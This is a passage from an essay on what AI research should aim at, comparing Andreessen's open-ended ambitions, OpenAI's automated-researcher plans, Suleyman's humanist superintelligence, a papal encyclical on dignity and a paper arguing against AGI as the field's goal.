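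His plan for energy shows what an aim without a stopping point can lead to. He proposes raising everyone to the level of rich countries and then multiplying that by 1,000. By Chaisson's figures, the first step would take the world from 19 to about 76 terawatts. The second would take it to 76,000, which is more than 60 per cent of all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. If this energy came from nuclear reactors on Earth, as Andreessen would like, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by more than 30 degrees. (He could move some of the reactors to other planets, but then the aim is no longer simply more energy.)

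OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI presents automated research as a means to other goals, since it could make advanced AI cheaper, help to keep AI systems under control and build defences against dangerous ones. But the company doesn't yet know how to safely let AI systems improve their successors without limit, and it says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

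OpenAI promises to slow down or stop if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk, and it did pause some training in 2026. But it judges the risk itself, and it names no level of capability that would be enough. Stopping work on one model may also have little effect on the company's overall work. When OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model in August, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent within a week, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models.

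By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI acknowledges that figures like the amount of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so an agent's workday isn't worth the same as a human's.

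Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, rejects capability as an end in itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he says his team is not climbing "a mountain for its own sake". He wants systems that excel in particular fields, such as medicine and clean energy, and stay under human control. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Microsoft is willing to give up some capability for this.

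An aim of this kind can set a point at which a system is good enough. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors who weren't allowed to consult books or colleagues solved about 20 per cent. A system that diagnosed every patient correctly would need no more skill at diagnosis. But even a perfect diagnosis is a proxy for health, because the patient still needs an effective treatment they can afford.

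Suleyman also thinks we should reject any technology that doesn't help people live happier and healthier lives, and that we should avoid harm first and accelerate afterwards. It would be hard for Microsoft to follow that second rule strictly, since he admits that nobody he has met can say how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than us. His narrower systems may be easier to control, but the companion he wants everyone to have doesn't sound very narrow, since it would help with learning, work and daily life.

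Pope Leo XIV starts from the people whom AI affects. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announces his letter on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age. According to the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* page, the letter's theme is human dignity as the criterion for guiding technical progress. On this view, capability is at best a means, and it becomes a danger when it is used to treat people as less than persons.

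Dignity can be a reason to refuse a technology, however capable it is, though it doesn't set an end point for research. It might be a reason to refuse a system that makes a warehouse more productive by monitoring its workers' every movement. Dignity is hard to score, which protects it from Goodhart's law but also makes it harder to apply. Two people who both believe in dignity may disagree about whether an AI companion comforts a lonely man or takes advantage of him.

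### The case against AGI as the goal

Many AI researchers describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most mental tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should give up this goal.

People use the term "AGI" to mean different things, and sharing the term hides their disagreements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in a contract that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a system that outperformed humans at most work might never make that much money if competition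 kept its price low.

A vague goal also leads to bad science, because almost any impressive result can count as a step toward it. Researchers can run an experiment, look at the result and then present the experiment as a test that their system passed. If they started with a definite hypothesis, they would have to say in advance which result would count against it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a neutral, purely technical quantity. For example, Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to environments that short programs can generate. A hospital ward takes a very long program to describe, so success there would add almost nothing to the score. Someone has to decide which abilities matter, and choosing a formula is one way to do that.

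Luck and money can determine what counts as progress in AI. Neural networks became dominant partly because the chips that suit them, which do many calculations at once, happened to be widely available. High benchmark scores bring researchers reputation and funding even when those scores are a poor guide to how well a system works in practice. Because computing power is expensive, a few companies largely choose the goals, and users, experts in other fields and the people who label the training data have little say.

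A developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for, but then nobody knows how to test it. Engineers can test a bridge for the loads it will carry, but a system that anyone can use for anything has no typical use to test.

The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals at once and giving outsiders a larger role in choosing them. If the field must have a single goal, the paper favors supporting and benefiting human beings. That is the right sort of end, but it is at least as vague as AGI, so it too would have to be turned into specific goals.

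They consider the alternative of keeping AGI and defining it better, and admit they can't rule it out. They object mainly that people want AGI to serve as a single unifying goal, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and that the word is now so hyped that a careful definition won't help.

### What a list of goals would miss

The best defense of AGI is that a general ability serves many ends at once. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". If one system can help with drug design, tax forms and lost luggage, it may be cheaper to build than a separate tool for each. No one can list in advance all the problems it will solve. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Lasers now repair eyes, read barcodes and carry most of the world's internet traffic, but a committee that had asked for a specific use in 1960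 might well have turned the project down.

Some evidence also suggests that general improvements in AI help with particular jobs. Demirer and colleagues followed programmers who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their commits fell at first and then levelled off, but rose sharply after Anthropic released a better general model, Opus 4.5. The jump came with the new model, so it was not simply the result of programmers learning to use the tool over time.

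This reply seems to me a good reason to fund research without a known use, but a much weaker reason to treat generality as the measure of success. Anyone who can't list the problems a general system will solve also can't list the ones it will cause. OpenAI restricted Astra because the model it wanted for research might also be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. It was safer to develop the laser without a known use, because it did nothing until somebody found one and built the rest of the machine.

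We can judge a general technology by pragmatic progress, meaning the problems it has helped to solve so far minus those it has created. This doesn't require a list of goals in advance. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system for diagnosis could track how many patients recover, how many the system harms and how long patients wait. If a more capable model improved none of these, the hospital would do better to spend the money on nurses.
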